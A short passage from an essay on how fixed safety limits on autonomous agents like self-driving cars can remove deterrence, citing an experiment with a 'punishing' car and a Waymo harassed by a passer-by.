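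Limits can also make a random policy useless. If pedestrians are sure that a car will never hit them, they have no reason to care when it brakes, unless something short of a collision still bothers them. The punishing car in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, for example, could delay an aggressive driver without risking a crash. The trapped Waymo could do very little to its attacker beyond recording him. Before fixing a limit, a developer should ask what the limit still allows the agent to do to someone who deliberately pushes against it. If the agent can do nothing, the limit may still be worth keeping, but someone else, such as the police or a platform that can ban the offender, has to deter the abuse.
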